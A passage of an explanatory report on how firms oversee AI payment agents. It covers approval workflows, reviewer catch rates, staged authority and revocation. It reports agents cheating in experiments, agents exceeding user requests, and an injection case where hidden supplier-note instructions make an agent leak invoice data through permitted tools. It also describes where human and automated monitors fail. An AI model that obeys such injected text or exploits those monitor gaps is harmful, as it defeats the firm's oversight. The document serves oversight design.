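The agent shouldn't choose its own reviewer. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool has a policy that determines who receives the approval request. For payments, the policy should name someone with enough signing authority who didn't create the supplier's record. The paper's system also saves the exact action, gives the agent an estimated wait time, and lets it work on other tasks. If the reviewer approves, the system resumes from the saved copy, so the agent can't change the amount after requesting approval.

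The company's own position may change while the agent waits. If another payment brings the account close to its £200,000 minimum before the clerk approves the £12,000 on Wednesday, the approval is out of date. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, handles this by running all the rules again after a person approves. The stop function should also cancel open requests. Otherwise, someone who finds an old request on Thursday could restart a payment that a colleague stopped on Tuesday.

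### When nobody answers

Four of the five systems that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tested wait indefinitely for an answer. The paper argues that software should never answer a request on a person's behalf, and suggests a single reminder as a compromise. This makes sense when a programmer is briefly away. In finance, a request left unanswered past the due date has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody decided to refuse it and the log doesn't show a refusal. Other designs set a deadline. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ends or holds the action when time runs out, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another reminder, a safe default or an orderly stop.

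One of Rupawalla's tasks shows what an agent may do if nobody has set a default. A customer sold a truck, repaid the loan on it and had $10,105.91 left. The customer wanted to keep some of this for wages and use the rest to reduce a credit line, but hadn't said how much to keep, and the manager who could find out was away. In one attempt, Grok asked and held the money until it learned that the amount was $6,000. In another, it noted that nobody had given a figure, put everything in the customer's operating account and offered to change this later. The manager came back, saw what it had done and, without checking with the customer, told it to leave the money there.

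Refusing by default is usually right because most delays cost little. Let D be the cost of failing to carry out a sound action in time. If nobody answers, refusing costs (1 − p) × D on average and proceeding costs p × L, so proceeding is cheaper only when p is below D ÷ (D + L). If paying the £12,000 invoice late costs £20 in interest, that threshold is 0.17%. The company should refuse even at the earlier figure of 0.2%, and p is surely much higher with only 38 boxes delivered.

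A margin call can reverse the answer. Suppose the manufacturer has a contract to buy euros later at a fixed price, and the euro falls. The contract is now worth less, so the broker demands £60,000 as security by 4 p.m. and will close the contract if the company doesn't pay. Replacing the contract would cost £8,000. By the same formula, paying is cheaper unless there is more than about a 12% chance that the demand is false. If the finance team is on a plane, waiting for approval will probably cost the company £8,000.

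However, p changes once people know the rule. If the agent pays urgent demands whenever nobody answers, a fraudster will send one when staff are away, such as on Christmas Eve. The company should therefore allow this default only for payments to the broker's account on file, up to an amount the finance director has set in advance, and only if the broker's own system confirms the demand. A false email alone would then not trigger a payment. Even if the confirmation were wrong, the money would go to the company's own account with the broker, and the broker could return it.

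The mandate should state this exception. The company can also reduce the need for it by naming a deputy who is always reachable, or by keeping spare money with the broker. When a crime is suspected, the agent should never proceed by default. If the nominated officer at a bank doesn't answer, the agent should hold the payment and contact the officer's deputy, however urgently the customer wants the money.

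## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The threshold for escalating a payment depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which was 60% in the main example. In recent experiments, people caught between about 14% and 76% of the bad actions an agent proposed, depending on who they were, what they saw and how many requests they had already answered.

Reviewers miss some errors because of automation bias and approval fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them,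 according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A clerk shows automation bias when they notice a strange account number but approve the payment because the agent is usually right. With approval fatigue, the clerk has stopped looking at account numbers because the last 200 were fine. Clearer evidence might help with automation bias, but it doesn't help with approval fatigue because the clerk isn't reading it.

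### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan.

To pay the interest, staff had to enter the loan in the software as if Revlon were repaying it, and direct the principal to an internal account. This required filling in three fields, but they filled in only one. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a third approved it, but all three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't state the amount, and the staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

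The three approvals therefore gave little more protection than one would have. Nobody compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million they meant to send. That comparison would have exposed the mistake regardless of what they believed about the fields.

Three people had approved the payment, and some lenders refused to return about $500 million of it. Citibank lost at trial, but an appeals court ruled in its favour in September 2022, partly because the loan was not due until 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

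### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader overrode with one click. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final pop-up showed the remaining amount, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

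The trader had tried to check the order's size. One field on the screen normally showed the order's value, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Because of the same fault, the soft warning about the order's total value showed only a message that the software could not find the total.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before a trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. The firm lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

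Citigroup's London desk had hard limits on individual stocks, at $2 billion each, but none on the total value of a basket, a group of shares traded together. The New York desk had had a hard basket limit since 2013, and in 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a limit on the basket would have cancelled the whole order.

The staff who monitored trading did not catch the error either. One team was covering for absent colleagues and failed to escalate 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

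### What experiments find

Neither case involved an AI agent, but experiments with agents have produced similar results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users to approve commands before it runs them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work with the agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

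Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and a finance clerk would probably be more careful with an employer's money. Still, fatigue can explain only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Many of the seven looked helpful, though, so some participants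 may have approved them because they liked the idea.

Fewer tests have used financial documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), three experienced reviewers examined loan applications containing AI-altered documents. They noted a well-supported concern about only 10.6% of the forged files. Three reviewers are far too few to represent a profession, and the applications contained no genuine files, so the test can't show how often the reviewers would suspect an honest applicant. Still, the result suggests that a clerk should phone the supplier to check an invoice instead of trying to spot a forgery by eye.

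Human reviewers can often reject an AI system's advice and still fail to catch its mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, and were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. In interviews reported by the European Commission, which ran the study, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

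People are more likely to accept errors when rejecting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so a firm may gain more from choosing its reviewers carefully than from paying them bonuses.

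Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. A clerk who knows the suppliers may therefore catch much more than 14% of errors. But expertise doesn't guarantee this, since the staff at Citibank and Citigroup were also professionals doing their own jobs.

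### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests; an earlier figure was 93%. The approval rate depends on how often the agent is right as well as how carefully people review its requests, so a high rate isn't proof of carelessness. If one payment in 500 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them. A reviewer who approved only 97% would be refusing many sound payments.

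The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they evidently read some requests closely. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A firm can learn more from whether reviewers open the evidence, how many known errors they catch and how long they take, since a clerk who approves a £12,000 invoice in two seconds has not read it.

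Experience changes how people supervise agents. jc-aiwiki, summarising a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code work without approving each action about 20% of the time, and users with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

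Watching for trouble suits programming better than instant payments, because people can often restore an earlier version of a file. But it can fail in programming too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do.

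### When most alarms are false

Bank analysts have long reviewed software alerts about transactions that might involve money laundering. Industry estimates commonly put false alarms at more than 90% of these alerts. If the figure is 95%, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 95% of the time. Analysts also seldom learn whether an alert they closed was genuine.

Managers can become overloaded too. In 2018 US authorities imposed penalties of $613 million on U.S. Bank, partly because it had limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle. The bank had tested transactions just below its alert thresholds and found suspicious activity, but then stopped the tests.

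These facts show that a firm can't safely reduce alerts just by raising a threshold until its analysts can keep up. It also has to keep checking a sample of what falls below the new threshold. The facts don't show how many genuine cases tired analysts miss, and few banks measure this.

If poorly chosen rules at the manufacturer's parent group stop 591 payments a day, only one of them fraudulent, reviewers need almost 20 hours to spend two minutes on each. If better rules stop 20 payments, including the same fraudulent one, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than three and a half hours.

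### Fewer requests

Yan's experiment is a useful warning about this remedy, because fewer requests did not improve the results:

| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | About 40% |

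Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan did not establish why, but the participants who set rules may have felt that those rules already kept them safe.

The experiment shows that reducing the number of requests is not enough. The remaining requests need to be the risky ones, and the reviewer needs to be able to see why they are risky. Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, though, so a clerk with 590 alerts might still benefit from having only 20.

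### Showing the effect of an action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers should see. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless on its own.

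Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
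| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers may do worse in real work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and people have less reason to be suspicious.

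Most live products give reviewers much less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval request is a raw command on a single line. In the Revlon case, a request in the best format would have read, "This will send $900 million out of the bank. You intended to send $7.8 million."

The agent's own reasoning is a poor substitute for such facts. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which found that explanations could make wrong recommendations more persuasive. Automated reviewers may have the same weakness. Anthropic's automated check performed worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, so Anthropic removed both from the check's input.

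The best display also depends on the type of error. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could find mistakes in credit decisions. Listing the data the system had used made wrong data harder to spot but flawed logic easier to challenge, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. A firm should therefore test its approval screen with the kinds of error it fears most.

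An AI system can help reviewers by pointing them to the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the defendant. Reviewers with an assistant that cited the relevant documents were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and generally 24% to 34% faster.

### Planted errors

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding a few false requests to the real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The manufacturer could give its clerk an invoice with a changed account number or a missing delivery record. The payment software must refuse the planted payment even if the clerk approves it.

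Small tests give only rough estimates. If the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. That is still enough to distinguish a useful check from one that catches 14% of errors. The parent group could get a better estimate by combining results from several reviewers.

Planted errors may also keep people alert, because a reviewer who expects to find something has a reason to look. But there is a stronger case for using them to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it, since none of these experiments tested whether they improve attention over months. If managers use them to punish people, reviewers can start refusing sound payments to be safe.

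### Independent second reviewers

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors independently miss only 16% between them, but they still miss 40% if they share the same mistaken belief, as at Citibank. The company should therefore have them check different evidence. One could compare the invoice with the delivery record while the other confirms the account number with the supplier.

A second reviewer adds little if the first is much better. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check alone caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, which would have raised the total to 943.

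AI reviewers resist some pressures that people don't. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. But the models endorsed only 44% of low-risk investments, compared with 78% for people, so a firm that relied on them might turn away a lot of good business.

Automated checks make mistakes too. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the missed cases, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with the check when the stakes are high.

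### Time to think

Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence, but a longer review isn't always better. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who read the chronological log took longer and did slightly worse than those who saw the combined effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people working with agents that had turned against them. They concluded that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to verify. When an agent asks to pay a new account, the system could therefore show the supplier's record next to the invoice, with the two account numbers highlighted.

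The company should also make refusing as easy as approving. If a clerk can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, Beck and colleagues' results suggest that more errors will get through. The clerk could instead choose from a few common reasons and add details later.

Forcing lenders to reconsider an AI model's uncertain predictions can harm loan applicants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who overrides an uncertain but favourable prediction and refuses the loan. If lenders do this more often to protected groups, the extra review leaves those groups worse off than the model alone would have.

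Telling reviewers about automation bias is the easiest remedy and probably one of the weakest. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that AI providers may do only this to meet their duty on automation bias under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

### Is a weak check better than none?

Some critics argue that a nominal human check mainly shifts blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person doing the check a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an example from 2018, when a self-driving car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors later charged the driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company testing the car.

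Human review can also create false confidence. An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) found that including a person made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that overseers have more reason to stop checking as an AI system improves. People may therefore review a treasury agent less carefully if it makes one mistake a year than if it makes one every week.

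Defenders of human checks reply that even a weak check has benefits. It creates a record of who approved a payment, and a dishonest employee who needs a colleague's approval may decide not to attempt fraud. These experiments did not measure deterrence, so its size is unknown. A person may also notice something that no rule covers. The Citigroup trader approved an order thousands of times too large, which is evidence against the claim that people reliably catch gross errors. But the trader also found the mistake before either monitoring team did, by looking at the actual position.

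Walter (2023) proposes using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This is a good rule for deciding what a firm may count as a safeguard, but a firm shouldn't remove every check that fails it, since a quick approval may be worth keeping for its record alone. If the manufacturer's clerk catches three of 20 planted errors, the finance director can keep the approvals but should set the agent's limits as though almost nobody were checking. The director should also look at the clerk's workload and approval screen before blaming the clerk, because a replacement would have the same problem.

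## Widening and withdrawing an agent's authority

The manufacturer's finance director can grant the treasury agent its full mandate in stages, starting by letting it only recommend payments. Before each stage, the company should collect specific evidence, and a named person should sign.

### Four stages of authority

The amounts and sample sizes here are only illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence to collect first | Who signs |
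|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | Propose payments, which the clerk makes | A test on 300 past invoices with known answers, 30 of them altered to look like fraud | Finance manager |
| Action after approval | Release payments that the clerk has approved | 600 recommendations that match the clerk's own decisions; tests of the runtime check and stop function | Finance manager |
| Action within low limits | Release up to £1,000 a payment and £10,000 a week alone | 3,000 proposals without an error; the clerk's catch rate on planted errors | Finance director |
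| Action within higher limits | Release up to £10,000 a payment and £50,000 a week alone | Three months at the low limits, checked against suppliers' statements; separate results for payments above £1,000 | Finance director, after an outside accountant reviews the evidence |

In the first stage, the clerk should decide what to pay before seeing the agent's recommendation. Otherwise the clerk may defer to the agent, and the 600 matches would prove little. In the second stage, the company should record an error whenever the clerk corrects a proposal, even though no money was lost.

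The low limits let the company see how the agent behaves when nobody approves its payments, while capping losses at £10,000 a week. Larger payments still go to the clerk, so the company can gather evidence on how the agent handles them before letting it release any alone.

The person who approves higher limits for an agent should not be the one whose budget benefits from it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", which means review by independent experts with enough influence to force changes. At a British bank, the senior manager accountable for the agent should sign for the higher limits.

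### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets a share p of payments wrong, and each payment is an independent trial. The chance of n payments in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

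| Clean payments | Upper bound on the error rate | Time for the manufacturer, at 30 a day | Time for the parent group, at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 working days | About an hour |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 working days | A day and a half |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 40 years | 150 working days |

One error in 3,000 payments raises the bound to about 1 in 630. The company would then need about 4,750 payments in total, with no second error, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

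An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one wrong payment about every seven weeks at the manufacturer, but two a day at the parent group. The group therefore needs a much lower rate, and it makes enough payments to test whether the agent meets it. The manufacturer can never collect enough evidence to justify removing the agent's limits.

### Why the true error rate may be higher

A clean record shows only that nobody noticed an error. If people notice a share d of errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). With 3,000 clean payments and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the bound is 1 in 600. If the reviewer catches only 14%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it is 1 in 140. The company can find more of the errors by checking payments against suppliers' monthly statements, which show missed and duplicate payments the clerk overlooked.

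Large payments are too rare for the overall record to show much about them. About 90 of the parent group's 3,000 payments would be above £10,000. Even if all 90 were correct, the upper bound on their error rate would be about 1 in 30. These payments average £40,000, so the expected loss could be as high as £1,300 per payment. The group should count large payments separately and test the agent on more of them before raising its limits.

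Payments are not really independent either. If the agent's errors come mainly from misreading invoice layouts, 3,000 payments to 400 suppliers test only 400 layouts, and the company could conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 130 layouts cause errors. A record from months without attempted fraud is also almost no evidence of how the agent handles fraud, so the tests need to include altered invoices.

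Conditions also change as suppliers update their models and other companies change their systems. If the agent's model changes every two months, the manufacturer sees about 1,260 payments from each version, which supports a bound of only 1 in 420. The manufacturer could combine the records of several versions, but only by assuming that the new model is as reliable as the old one.

The manufacturer should therefore set limits mainly by the loss it can afford. The record is still useful because it can quickly show that an agent is performing much worse than expected.

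### What American model guidance covers

Banks were deciding how far to trust models long before they had agents. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, the possibility of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

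On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance describes validation as assessing whether a model performs as expected. Validators examine whether the design is sound, compare the model's output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring the model as conditions change. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the Federal Reserve suggests controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

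A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores payments for fraud, but not an agent that releases the payments. Even for conventional models, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against a bank whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

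American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises the agencies for leaving it to bankers to sort out the risks of agents. There is a reasonable case for excluding agents from the guidance, since it concerns models that produce numerical estimates. Validators can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but an agent may have several acceptable ways to pay the same invoice. Still, the exclusion leaves banks without agreed standards for systems that can act on their own. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

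The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

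Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may require approval at important points in a system's life and reassess the system after any material change. This approach suits granting authority in stages, but the framework sets no requirements for banks and does not specify a number of clean trials.

Examiners can ask difficult questions about AI even without a binding rule, and by June they had begun asking about it in routine bank examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A bank that widened an agent's authority without keeping the evidence for that decision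 would struggle to answer examiners' questions.

### When a supplier updates the model

A bank that buys an agent usually cannot inspect the model's code or training data. The agent's seller may not be able to either, because it often rents the model from another company. SR 26-2 accepts that suppliers may withhold such details, but still recommends that banks understand a bought model's design and performance, validate it and monitor its results. The guidance does not cover agents, but the same approach is sensible for them.

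Validating a bought agent means testing the whole system on the firm's own work. The supplier may have tested the agent on clean invoices in one currency, while the manufacturer receives crooked scans in two currencies. The manufacturer should run the agent with its own instructions and payment rules, and with copies of its tools that cannot move money.

A validation result applies only to the version the company tested. The contract should therefore keep the agent on a fixed model version, require notice of updates, and give the company time to test a new version before the supplier withdraws the old one. A small manufacturer may not be able to negotiate all these terms, but it can choose a supplier that offers them. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list proposed guidance on third-party risk from 11 September, so American banks may get more advice on supplier relationships.

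Some suppliers may change a system without telling customers. The manufacturer can check for this by giving the agent the same 20 test invoices every morning. Small differences are normal because a model's output varies, but if the agent usually escalates four of the 20 and suddenly escalates none, every payment should require the clerk's approval until the supplier explains why.

### Which changes should suspend authority

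A company needs to decide in advance which changes are material. If every small edit suspends the agent, staff will find ways to avoid reporting edits. The manufacturer could use these rules:

| Change | Example | What happens until the retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier moves to a newer model | The clerk approves every payment |
| New tool | A browser for downloading invoices | The new tool stays off; existing authority continues |
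| New data source | Invoices arrive through a supplier's website | The clerk approves payments based on that source |
| New instructions | "Take early-payment discounts" | The old instructions stay in use |
| Tighter limit | The weekly cap falls from £50,000 to £30,000 | Existing authority continues under the new cap |

Changing the model suspends more of an agent's authority than any other change, because it can affect everything the agent does, including how often it asks for help. Edits to the instructions need testing even when they look minor, because a single sentence led many agents to cheat in Vaid's experiments.

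The company should retest the whole task, since a new browser may be safe alone but not when combined with email. This need not cost the manufacturer much. Software can compare the agent's answers on 300 past invoices with the correct ones. If 15 differ and the clerk spends ten minutes on each, the review takes two and a half hours. Approving every payment for the following week takes another five hours. At £25 an hour, the staff time costs about £190, or £2,250 a year if the model changes every month.

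A retest of this size has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the agent's error rate is 1%, but only a 26% chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000. It can therefore catch a bad update but cannot show that a new version is as good as a very reliable old one. The agent should get its low limits back first, and the higher ones only after more evidence.

Approving every payment for a week would take the parent group 333 hours and cost about £8,300. The group could instead let the new version handle a tenth of its payments while the old one handles the rest. Approving that tenth for a week would cost about £830, and a bad update would affect fewer payments. This works only if the supplier can run both versions at once.

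Delaying an update is also risky, because the old version may have a security flaw that the new one fixes. In that case the company should install the update at once and have the clerk approve every payment. SR 26-2 suggests a similar approach for models that a bank needs before validation is complete.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

Few firms have experience of this kind of testing, and the FCA is trying to build it through AI Live Testing. The scheme is for firms ready to use AI in live markets, and they get guidance from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, as they develop and assess their systems. A separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, supports earlier experiments.

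The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each for AI Live Testing. The first began in October 2025 and focused on retail finance. Its firms' uses of AI included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The scheme is meant to answer questions about how to evaluate, govern and monitor live AI systems. The second group, which started testing in April 2026, includes Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026).

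The scheme has not yet produced its main results. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* described a plan to publish an evaluation in spring 2026. FF News (2026) reports that the second group's tests run until the end of 2026 and that the evaluation is now due in the first quarter of 2027. So far, other firms have learned from the tests mainly through the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice.

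Even a full evaluation will probably reveal more about how to test AI than about how often agents fail, because a group of 10 to 20 firms that applied to take part and received expert help is not representative of the industry. It would help most if the FCA published what evidence each firm required before widening a system's authority, and which tests found problems that earlier ones had missed.

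### Taking authority away

After a serious incident, the company should first use the stop function, which halts the agent and cancels its pending payments. The agent's credentials (the passwords or digital keys that give it access to other systems) may still work, so someone should revoke them at the bank, in the email system and anywhere else the agent has access. Some keys keep working until they expire, so the company should issue keys that last only minutes. Staff can practise by revoking a test credential and confirming that a £1 payment then fails.

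A less serious incident may require only lower limits. Software should lower them automatically, because a manager may hesitate to interrupt a system that saves money. At the manufacturer, one wrong payment above £1,000 could send every payment back to the clerk that day. Anyone on the finance team should be able to reduce the agent's authority, but only the finance director should be able to restore it.

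The parent group needs a different trigger. With 2,000 payments a day and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would average two errors a day, so suspending the agent after every error would keep it suspended almost permanently. If the group instead reduced the agent's limits after seven errors in one day, a reduction would happen by chance only about once a year. If the average rose to ten errors a day, there would be an 87% chance of a reduction on the first day. These figures assume that staff notice every error on the day it happens, so the group should also watch for faster signs, such as a sudden rise in payments that the runtime check refuses.

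A bank may also have to report the incident. US banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). A stolen agent credential could lead to such a breach, but a mistake over an invoice probably would not. In Britain, a regulated firm must tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

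The manufacturer must tell its bank without undue delay if it learns that someone has stolen or misused its payment login. If the agent emails employees' bank details to a stranger, the manufacturer may have to report this to the data protection regulator within 72 hours. When it revokes the agent's access, it should keep the agent's logs so that staff can work out what happened and whom to tell.

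Before restoring any authority, the company should find the cause and reproduce the failure with test tools. If the agent paid an invoice twice because the bank's confirmation arrived late, staff should repeat the late confirmation and show that the agent now waits. They should add that case to the 300 invoices for future retests. The agent can then return to acting after approval and earn back its limits.

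### The pressure to restore authority

Withdrawing authority is much harder when too few people are left to do the work. The parent group would need nine people to check every payment. Suppose it has kept only two clerks since it introduced the agent. Together they can check about 450 payments a day, so the queue grows by 1,550 a day. Within a week, suppliers will be complaining, and managers may restore the agent's previous limits before anyone understands the incident.

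People who rely on AI can also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before AI assistance was introduced. After the doctors had become used to it, they found growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. But a clerk who has spent a year approving an agent's proposals could similarly get out of practice at matching invoices or resolving a dispute with a supplier.

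The OCC's framework suggests that banks may document and test how they would suspend a consequential system, continue the work and recover. Morrison Foerster notes that these arrangements may include fallback processes. The parent group could use a simple script to pay regular bills such as rent, have the clerks handle wages and urgent suppliers first, and leave invoices that are not yet due. It could also train staff from other departments to help.

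The group should test this plan by working without the agent for one day every three months. If the clerks can't make that day's essential payments, the group should hire or train more people before it widens the agent's authority further. Keeping enough trained clerks uses up some of the savings from automation, but without them the group could not leave the agent switched off and still make its essential payments.

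## Agents that customers send to their banks

The manufacturer can check its treasury agent's payments against the mandate because its own finance director signed it. When the agent asks the manufacturer's bank to pay £9,000 to a machine parts supplier, the bank sees a payee, an amount and a date, but not the mandate's rule excluding suppliers whose account details changed in the last 30 days. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the bank may not even know that software sent the request.

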